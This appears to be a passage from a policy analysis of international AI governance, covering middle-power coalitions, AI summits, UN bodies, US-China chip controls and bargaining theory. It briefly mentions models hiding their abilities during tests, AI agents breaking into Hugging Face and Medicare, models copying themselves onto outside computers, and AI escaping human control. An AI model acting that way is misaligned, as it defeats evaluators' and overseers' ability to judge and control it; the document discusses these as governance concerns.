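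PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for putting pressure on companies. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets depend on tests before deployment and independent audits. They would also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents.

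Suppose the coalition makes such a threat against an American developer that earns $20 billion a year in profit, $6 billion of it in the coalition's countries. If tests and audits would cost the company $1 billion, it would comply. Even if countries making up half of that market left the coalition, refusing would risk $3 billion to save $1 billion. But if the coalition demanded a training limit that would cost the company $10 billion by letting rivals overtake it, the company would do better to leave the coalition's markets. The coalition could therefore probably use the threat to get tests and audits, but not a limit on training.

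That calculation leaves out the US government, which could order a company not to cooperate, as it did with British testers. It could also respond by imposing tariffs or delaying chip licences. A coalition that carried out its threat would also cut its own hospitals and businesses off from the best models. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

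Some supporters of cooperation have a more modest aim. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice of technology. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI", meaning national strategies for influencing, developing and deploying the technology in line with a country's own interests. Such strategies could make a coalition harder to bully. But they could also use up money and chips that its members might have pooled, and create more developers for an agreement to cover.

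Market pressure would have less effect on Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, since people can download those models even in countries where the company may not sell. Beijing may care more about its standing with developing countries. China says it wants the UN to lead on AI, and Kenya and South Africa have asked the UN's members to explore an institution with verification powers. China could find their request harder to dismiss than a demand from Washington.

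The coalition has few joint projects so far. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 12 November, Britain and Norway "committed to explore" cooperation, such as having their AI institutes share methods for testing models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says Britain is also considering a law to require reports of serious AI incidents. If several countries passed similar laws, they could warn one another about incidents on their own territory without waiting for the United States or China.

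### What the summits have required

Since 2023 governments have held a series of AI summits, none of which has put a legal duty on anyone.

| Meeting | What participants promised | Who promised it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | To work together on AI risks and support a scientific report | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | To publish safety frameworks and hold back models whose risks they can't keep within limits | 16 companies |
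| Paris, February 2025 | To make AI open, inclusive and safe | About 60 countries, but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | To cooperate voluntarily on access, benefits and trustworthy AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | To disclose known risks and have ways to shut models down | Seven companies |
| Geneva, planned for June 2027 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

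The most specific promises came from companies. At Seoul they agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain limits. But each company chose its own limits, and several hadn't published a framework by the deadline.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, organised the latest round by video on 9 November. Governments and companies support the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Under the call, evaluations should cover misuse and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory so that outsiders could compare companies. However, the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to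 Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told reporters after the call that countries should exchange more information about risks but could supervise models in different ways. Her position shows that a government can support cooperation without wanting common rules.

Larger meetings have generally produced vaguer texts. The Paris and New Delhi declarations attracted more countries than Bletchley's partly because they gave more attention to access and benefits, which most governments want. Agreement on those subjects, though important, doesn't bring a training limit any closer. Macron's term ends in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit, so the Paris Call will soon need another leader to promote it.

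The summits led to practical work among public testing bodies. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China did not join. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model and found that small differences in method could change the results.

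If a laboratory in London gives a model ten attempts at a task and one in Singapore allows a single attempt, the model could pass a shared test in London and fail it in Singapore. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science can work out common methods, but no member has to use them or act on a bad result. The members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name in December 2025.

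### What the United Nations has done

AI has quickly become a major subject at the UN. In September 2026, 135 countries mentioned it in their speeches to the General Assembly, up from about 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* reports these figures, which Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, gave to Goldberg.

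The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI, and neither can tell a government what to do.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights, the economy and security. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it. Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science currently can't guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

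A report by experts from every region is harder for Beijing or Washington to dismiss as the other's propaganda. The warning is a reason for governments to act before the evidence is complete, but they can't determine from it how early to act or which restrictions would be worth imposing.

The Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva the following week. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups had two days to discuss AI governance, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The General Assembly set it up as a forum for discussion that produces a summary by its co-chairs rather than a negotiated agreement.

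The Security Council has much more power because it can bind every UN member. In 2004 it ordered all states to outlaw the supply of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to groups such as terrorists. It could similarly order states to report dangerous AI incidents, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such an order.

In September 2026 the council only held a briefing. The Associated Press reported that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei spoke at it. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former senior official of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complains that Bengio was the only outside speaker who didn't represent the industry. Many council members also said the council shouldn't intrude on the work of other UN bodies. The briefing was useful because it brought the warnings to the five governments that can block a binding order,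 though it didn't oblige any of them to respond.

In November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Its organisers did not intend to negotiate rules. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to create a framework for managing AI risks by next year, with credible and independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

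WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres also proposed a fund to help countries build their own expertise. The fund responds to a common complaint, which Gill also makes, that AI can do harm wherever people deploy it without safeguards or knowledge of local conditions, and not only at the frontier. In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses how richer and poorer countries disagree about which risks matter. A government worried about a biased welfare system may see little reason to work on a limit on AI training unless it also gets help with its own problem.

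Dwan also describes a recent setback in talks on a treaty to restrict weapons that choose their own targets. The UN has discussed such weapons since 2013 without agreeing on a treaty, which is a bad sign for a UN limit on AI training. However, armies have a particular interest in these weapons, and not every government has a similar interest in frontier models.

### Beijing's UN and Washington's G20

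China has asked for the UN to have a central role. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, supports talks within the UN on an international institution for AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai.

A large UN forum suits China because every state has one vote in the General Assembly and many developing countries share China's objection to American chip restrictions. China would also find it easier to shape a body in Shanghai than one in Washington or London. Its concern about safety may still be sincere, but it has not endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call. It may want a UN body to spread technology rather than inspect Chinese laboratories.

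Before a G20 ministers' meeting in North Carolina in September, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new institutions for overseeing AI. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The ministers agreed on a consensus statement (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026). It covered AI, research, intellectual property, workers' skills and supply chains (*G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology*, 2026).

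There is a reasonable argument for the American position. A new agency would take years to build and might still be writing rules for today's models after they were obsolete. It could also give governments that censor their citizens a say over a technology that people use to communicate. Existing bodies can do some of the work. In the week of the ministers' meeting, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability.

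No existing body has the staff or authority to inspect a data centre for forbidden training. If governments refuse to create any new institution, they therefore rule out an international inspectorate, however much verification technology improves. They could still set up an incident channel or exchange test methods.

The United States also offers other countries cooperation on its own terms. In October it launched the Kyoto Vision, which 16 other governments endorsed. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes it as a plan to speed up scientific discovery with AI and give more researchers access to powerful computers. Germany and Kazakhstan support both this plan and the call from Finland and Norway.

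The G20 decides by consensus and can't enforce its declarations. Its foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint text in Atlanta in October, so the United States issued a statement alone, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who say Washington has emptied the agenda and wants the December summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

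Britain will set the agenda next. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered to act as an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. Like Tolba in the ozone talks, he must rely on drafting and persuasion, but unlike Tolba he represents a government, which needs American permission to test the best models. Trump could also block any text at the Manchester summit, leaving Burnham to issue a chair's statement instead.

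### What an international body would do

In 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and co-authors, described four possible international bodies. One would assess the science, another would set standards and check that countries follow them, a third would spread beneficial AI to poorer countries, and a fourth would run joint safety research. Governments have since built parts of the first and third, but very little of the other two.

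| Function | Older model | What exists for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | The UN panel and the report that began at Bletchley | A right to see companies' private evidence |
| Standard-setting | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | The institute network and technical standards bodies | Audits of whether governments apply the standards |
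| Inspection | IAEA | Nothing | Members, inspectors and legal access |
| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Small joint tests | A shared laboratory with enough computing power |
| Sharing benefits | Global health funds | 27 UN-supported centres that help countries build expertise | Guaranteed money and computing power |

The IPCC reviews published research, and its member governments approve the summary line by line. They can't easily reject the wording later, but a full assessment cycle takes years. Governments need reports on AI faster than that, and companies hold much of the best evidence. A developer might know that its model hides its abilities during tests long before an outside scientist can publish anything about it.

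The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and audits whether each government enforces them, rather than inspecting every aircraft itself. A similar body for AI could check whether a government has the four domestic abilities (learning, testing, stopping and penalising), while that government supervised its own companies. The US government might accept this more readily than foreign inspectors in private laboratories. The drawback is that a government might have good laws and still ignore a secret project it was running itself.

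About 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, asked for something close to this in October. They want an international body to set rules for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents that would eventually become public. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, didn't sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. He may be right about the cause, and a registry would still help other engineers avoid the same failures.

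The IAEA is the usual model for inspection, but the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The five countries it recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily, at sites they choose. An AI inspectorate would instead have to concentrate on the two leading countries in AI. The IAEA also can't punish violations. It can report them to the Security Council, where an accused superpower could veto the response.

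At CERN, member countries share the cost of machines that would be hard for any of them to build alone. A similar laboratory for AI safety could publish its methods for everyone and give smaller countries access to expertise. But CERN's physics has little immediate commercial or military value. An AI safety laboratory that needed frontier models would have to persuade companies to lend them and persuade governments to trust all its staff.

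### One agency or many

In 2023 Sam Altman and two of OpenAI's other founders proposed a body like the IAEA for superintelligence, and Guterres supported the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead predicted a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy is divided this way among treaties, scientific bodies, funds and groups of cities.

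This lets China join a scientific panel without joining a military arrangement, and it lets a small group start before everyone agrees. Institutions can also begin with voluntary promises and make some of them law later. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) likewise recommend strengthening the existing weak set of institutions, because rivalry between states and disagreement over priorities make anything more ambitious unrealistic.

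In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) go further and call the decentralised arrangement the best fit for such a fast-changing technology. They compare it with the internet, which has no central government and can route traffic around a failure. If one forum stalls, others can continue, and governments can see which approach works.

They also point to network effects, the idea that a network's value grows roughly with the square of its number of members. Ten bodies can form 45 pairs, and 20 can form 190. The two bodies in a pair might exchange useful information, but they could also adopt conflicting rules, and a small country with three AI specialists can't attend all the meetings. Carnegie also warns about gaps, duplication, and forum shopping, in which a government that dislikes one body turns to another or creates a rival.

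Having several testing institutes makes an agreement safer if governments act on the strictest result, but less safe if companies can choose the most lenient one. Suppose two independent institutes each have a 60% chance of noticing that a model is dangerous. If a company needs approval from both, they will stop a dangerous model 84% of the time. If it needs approval from only one, they will stop it 36% of the time, which is worse than the 60% a single institute would achieve.

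Scientific assessment also benefits from several reports, because comparing them may reveal mistakes. But if two agencies kept separate registers of chips, each could assume that the other was watching a particular data centre, and a country could show them different records. For a training limit, it would be worth creating a central register and one procedure for declaring a violation, even if many other bodies supplied the evidence.

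Kerry and colleagues called efforts to centralise AI governance premature in February 2025, before AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and Medicare. Those incidents strengthen the case for common containment rules, but they did not reduce the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, which was another reason to expect a network rather than a central body.

A new international body could start with a small group of countries. IPS Journal gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members work without a treaty. They agree on standards, review one another and publish lists of countries that fall short, and banks then treat business with those countries as riskier. In an AI version, chip suppliers and cloud companies could run extra checks on customers from countries that tolerate poor AI containment.

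The task force also kept a powerful member, the United States, off its lists in 2016, even though it gave the country its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies. An AI body might likewise get Malaysia or the Emirates to tighten their controls while having little effect on the two countries that matter most.

It took a crisis for oil-importing countries to found the International Energy Agency, another of IPS Journal's examples. They did so in November 1974, about a year after an Arab embargo cut their supplies. Chatham House (2026) thinks coordination on AI is nearly impossible now, because the United States and China put national advantage first and middle powers are falling further behind. It advises governments and companies to prepare now for an AI crisis and the chance to cooperate that might follow. They could agree on the text of an emergency reporting rule, decide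 how Taiwan would take part, and arrange which laboratories would examine the model that caused the crisis. Otherwise, they would have to settle all of this while trying to contain the damage.

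## Obstacles to agreement between governments

Governments might not sign an agreement even if they had a draft ready for an emergency. They could disagree about how dangerous AI is, or fear that the agreement would help their rival more than it helped them. They might doubt that the other side would keep its word, or negotiate so slowly that the terms were out of date before anyone signed. Better monitoring would help with some of these problems, but it wouldn't resolve disagreements about how much danger to expect or how much a rival's success matters.

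### Disagreement about the danger

A government will accept a limit on advanced AI if it expects the limit to prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose a limit would cause each of two countries 5 units of harm and halve the chance of an accident that would cause each of them 100. A government that puts the chance of an accident at 20% expects the limit to prevent 10 units of harm, so it accepts. A government that puts the chance at 4% expects the limit to prevent only 2, so it refuses.

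The more worried government could pay the other one slightly more than 3 to join and still benefit. A deal is therefore possible despite the disagreement, but each government has a reason to seem less worried than it is. According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials have learned to expect Beijing to say it is behind and then obtain concessions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the newspaper that some people in Washington can't believe China is focused on everyday uses of AI. They suspect it of hiding a programme to build human-level AI.

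Qi Haotian of Peking University argues in *超越二元论* (2025) that when countries judge a risk differently, they will also differ in how willing they are to cooperate and what precautions they take, which makes friction more likely. He also distinguishes how serious a risk is from how easily people can recognise it. Technical failures are usually easy to recognise, while slow, indirect effects are not. This suggests that two governments could agree about the risk of an AI agent hacking into a hospital long before they agree about the risk of superintelligence.

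Scientists can't settle the question for governments. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, though the median answer was 5%. Respondents also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but most wanted research on reducing the risks to have a higher priority. They answered before AI agents had broken into anything important, so their views may have changed.

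The gap between the two countries may be narrowing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that they are starting to agree that AI safety is important. Xiao cites recent public comments by the heads of DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, about human-level AI and the need to evaluate its safety. Company heads don't speak for the Chinese government, but only two years earlier, officials in Geneva had dismissed such concerns as academic.

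Accidents also give the two governments something concrete to discuss. In *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), China's state broadcaster CCTV retold a CNN story about an American intelligence analyst whose chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report. People can see why that was dangerous without a theory of superintelligence.

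### A shared scale instead of a red line

Liu Chong has proposed a way to cooperate despite the disagreement. He heads a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The *South China Morning Post* reported his proposal on 30 September, shortly after the Washington summit, according to Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자' 美에 제안* (2026).

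Liu doubts that negotiators can draw a clear line between safe and dangerous AI while the technology is changing so fast. He proposes that the two countries agree on a common vocabulary for risks and adjust their response as the risk changes. They would need to decide how much independence makes an AI system dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow down or stop training. Neither country would have to share its models' parameters or adopt the other's industrial policy.

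Governments wouldn't have to agree on how likely a danger is if they agreed in advance how to respond to specific test results. Suppose two governments promise to stop a training run if a test shows that the model can copy itself onto outside computers. A government that thinks this will almost never happen expects to give up almost nothing, while one that thinks it is likely gets the protection it wants. They would still have to agree that the result is alarming and trust each other to report it.

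In 1990 international agencies introduced a scale for nuclear accidents, from 0 to 7, so that officials everywhere could describe an accident in the same terms. Japan first rated the 2011 accident at Fukushima as a 4 and took a month to raise it to 7. A government would have even more reason to hesitate if a higher rating for an AI system obliged it to stop an expensive training run. It could also press for a lower rating when a rival was catching up. A fixed red line would leave governments less to argue about.

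Liu's proposal also serves Chinese interests. He wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of the most advanced American models are closed to outsiders. He also doesn't want a few leading companies to decide how the world governs AI. Given his institute's ties, the idea probably doesn't offend China's security officials, but the government hasn't adopted it as policy.

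Some Americans want something similar. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two governments establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. Unofficial work on a shared vocabulary began several years ago. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held talks on AI and security since 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). They had met 14 times by June 2026, and Tsinghua CISS counts three reports on AI terminology from each side. Officials could start from those reports instead of writing new definitions.

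### Why a state may refuse a deal that benefits it

Two governments that agree about the danger may still reject a deal because of relative gains, the difference between what each gets out of it. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) expresses this as a formula. If a state gains *V*, its partner gains *W*, and *k* measures how much the state minds falling behind, the deal is worth *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*) to the state.

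Suppose a deal gives the United States 3 and China 5, and the United States subtracts *k* times the gap from its own gain. If *k* is 1, the deal is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to the United States, which accepts. If *k* is 2, the deal is worth 3 − 4 = −1, and the United States refuses even though it would gain 3. In general, a state accepts only if its gain is at least *k*/(1 + *k*) times its partner's. With *k* = 1 it must get at least half as much as its partner, and with *k* = 4 at least 80% as much.

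Other political scientists accept that relative gains can matter but dispute how often they do. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states have little reason to mind a partner's gains unless the partner could use them in a war. Duncan Snidal showed the same year that the problem shrinks when many countries take part, since a state that falls behind one partner may pull ahead of others. Relative gains are still likely to matter for AI, because it has military uses and only two countries are competing for first place.

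### Chips as an example

Both governments have turned down gains from the trade in Nvidia's H200 chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. In January 2026, it began judging applications case by case for chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed (BIS, 2026).

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists several conditions that sellers had to meet. For example, sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that by May the US government had approved sales of 272,000 older AI chips to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker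 BYD.

American critics objected that the sales would strengthen China more than the income would strengthen the United States. Beijing in turn worried about becoming dependent on American suppliers, so it restricted H200 imports to make Chinese companies buy domestic processors. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

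On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them and related products there in one quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason. Jensen Huang, the strongest advocate of the sales, has since returned as chief executive, so the halt may not last.

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. The rule of 16 November is meant to restrict this by requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in other countries under US arms embargoes, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of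 about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, 750 H100s could do a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about six and a half weeks, but they would take 42 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent computers for ordinary work but makes it much harder to train a frontier model abroad.

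The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The US government thinks smugglers may send chips on to China from those countries. American companies that run data centres in those countries are exempt, according to Outlook India.

Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites IFP estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that IFP expected smuggled chips to provide another 7%. If the United States cut off both and China replaced neither, Chinese developers would have about 40% less computing power than forecast.

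Accusations of copying make Washington still less willing to share anything. The White House's April memo accused Chinese actors of distilling American models and stripping out the safety protections, according to the Los Angeles Times. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow them to buy. The claim needs confirmation, but an official who believed it would expect China to gain more from almost any technical exchange.

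### Whether chip controls help or prevent a deal

Supporters of the controls can argue that they give Beijing a reason to negotiate. The American missiles deployed in Europe in 1983 later gave Reagan something to trade, and a president who wanted inspections in China might trade access to chips in the same way. The controls also keep more advanced chips in places where Washington can trace them. Under the November rule, data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers, which would produce some of the records an inspector needs.

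But Washington can bargain with the controls only if it is willing to relax them. Bessent left them out of his September offer. According to HeadTopics, Trump told Fox News in November that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If so, Beijing could get the chips by waiting. The controls will also become less useful as Chinese factories improve, and Washington will find it harder to trace the computing power of Chinese companies that switch to domestic chips.

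Beijing says the controls damage its relationship with Washington. A foreign ministry spokesman called the November rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect the November dialogue on AI safety.

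China can do real damage by restricting exports of raw materials. It produces 99% of the world's raw gallium, a metal used in semiconductors and defence systems, and about 80% of its natural graphite. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many people saw as retaliation for earlier chip controls. It later suspended the ban as part of the trade truce.

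Beijing has held back so far. Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen two days after the new rule came out. On 24 November China extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It did not withdraw the extension when Washington announced the next day that it planned a 20% tariff. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, but retained a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

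This is good evidence that chip controls don't prevent the two governments from talking. It is much weaker evidence that they could agree to limit training while the controls remain, because a limit would turn China's shortage of chips from a temporary problem into a permanent one. To get China to agree, Washington would probably have to offer some access to chips, or accept a ceiling low enough that its advantage in chips mattered less.

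Geoffrey Hinton offers a different reply to the problem of relative gains. In an interview with CCTV, he argues that the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate to prevent nuclear war in the 1950s because neither wanted one, and that today no country wants AI to take over. If AI escaped everyone's control, no country would gain an advantage over the others. His argument works best for accidents that would hurt rival countries about equally, and it depends on their governments believing such accidents could happen.

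### Promises when power is shifting

Even a fair deal can fail if one country expects to be much stronger soon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state whose power is growing can't bind itself to limit its demands later, so its rival may prefer a damaging conflict now. The danger is that the rising state will become strong enough to demand new terms, rather than that a state will be tempted to break the current ones, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

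Suppose two governments are competing for control over AI, which is worth 100 a year for the next ten years. An all-out contest, such as a war, an unrestrained race or a campaign of sabotage, would decide who gets it, and each side would lose 50 in the contest whether or not it won. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning today, it expects 0.8 × 1,000 − 50 = 750, and its rival expects 0.2 × 1,000 − 50 = 150. A deal that gave them 800 and 200 would be better for both.

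Now suppose the rival's chance of winning will rise to 60% in a year. Control over the remaining nine years is worth 900, so the rival could then expect 0.6 × 900 − 50 = 490 from a contest and would demand at least that much. The leader could keep at most 410 of the 900, plus 100 from the first year, for a total of 510. It would therefore prefer a contest today, from which it expects 750, even though its rival sincerely promised it 800.

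AI could quickly shift power toward either the United States or China. American officials may fear that China will catch up in chips, while Chinese officials may fear that American companies will automate their research and leave China behind for good. Either government could conclude that it should act while it still can.

An agreement can reduce the problem by slowing the shift. If the rival's chance rose only from 20% to 25%, it could demand 0.25 × 900 − 50 = 175 after the first year. The leader could then get up to 825 from a deal, more than it expects from a contest. A joint cap on chips might slow the shift, as might Plan A's ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same rate. But the country that is behind would have to accept staying behind, which a government worried about relative gains wants to avoid.

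### Changes of government

A promise can also fail because a new leader doesn't want to keep it. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Barack Obama made the deal without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. Four months earlier, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

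Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran cut its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98%, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. Trump withdrew from the deal anyway in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He argued that its main limits would expire too soon and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the 3.67% the deal allowed.

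When Trump left the deal, other governments learned that complying with an agreement doesn't guarantee that the United States will keep it. China, as a party to the deal, saw this at first hand. Opponents of the deal can reasonably say that Trump was entitled to leave an agreement he had always opposed.

American policy on AI has changed just as abruptly. In January 2025, five days before Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide limits on chip exports. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It then loosened the rules on H200 chips in January 2026 and tightened those on rented computing power in November.

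China is less likely to have a sudden change of leader. The Straits Times reports that most observers expect Xi to win a fourth term at the Party congress in 2027. That makes his promises easier to predict, but it also means few people could hold him to them if he changed his mind.

A treaty or a law would make an agreement harder to leave, though Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty as well as the Iran nuclear deal. Negotiators can do more to protect an agreement by arranging the exchange so that neither side has to give up much before the other does. Under the nuclear deal, Iran destroyed equipment in return for sanctions relief that the United States could cancel in months. An AI agreement could use smaller steps, with each country renewing its concessions every few months as long as the other did.

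If the United States offered China computing power in exchange for inspections of Chinese data centres, renting it out would work better than selling chips. The US government can't take back a chip once Nvidia has delivered it to Shanghai, but it can order an American-controlled data centre in Malaysia to cut off a customer the same day. If a licence for remote access were renewed only while inspections continued, both countries would lose something by leaving the agreement. China might dislike depending on a service that the United States could switch off, and would probably ask for something equally reversible in return.

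### Talks that take longer than the technology

Major arms treaties have taken from three months to nine years to negotiate. The last column of the table shows how many times the length of tasks AI can do would have doubled during each negotiation, assuming it doubles every four months.

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | In force | Doublings before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 | February 1922 | August 1923 | Less than 1 |
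| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 7 to 8 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 18 |
| START | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 27 |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | About 3 |

The four-month figure comes from work on time horizons by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months.

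At that rate, the length of tasks that models can do would double six times during a two-year negotiation, a 64-fold increase. If a model could do a 16-hour task when the talks began, its successor could do a task of about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work, when they ended.

The rate is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days since 2019. Over two years, the faster rate would multiply task length by about 290 and the slower one by about 13. METR later corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The trend could also slow down, and nobody should expect it to continue for 27 doublings. An agent that can work alone for months could do more harm than one that needs help every hour, but longer tasks don't necessarily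 mean greater danger.

Slow talks would weaken the terms as well. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after two years of talks, a proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a capability that had required 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Negotiators would have to lower the limit to about 10²³ FLOP to keep it as strict as they intended, and the country that had gained most during the talks might refuse.

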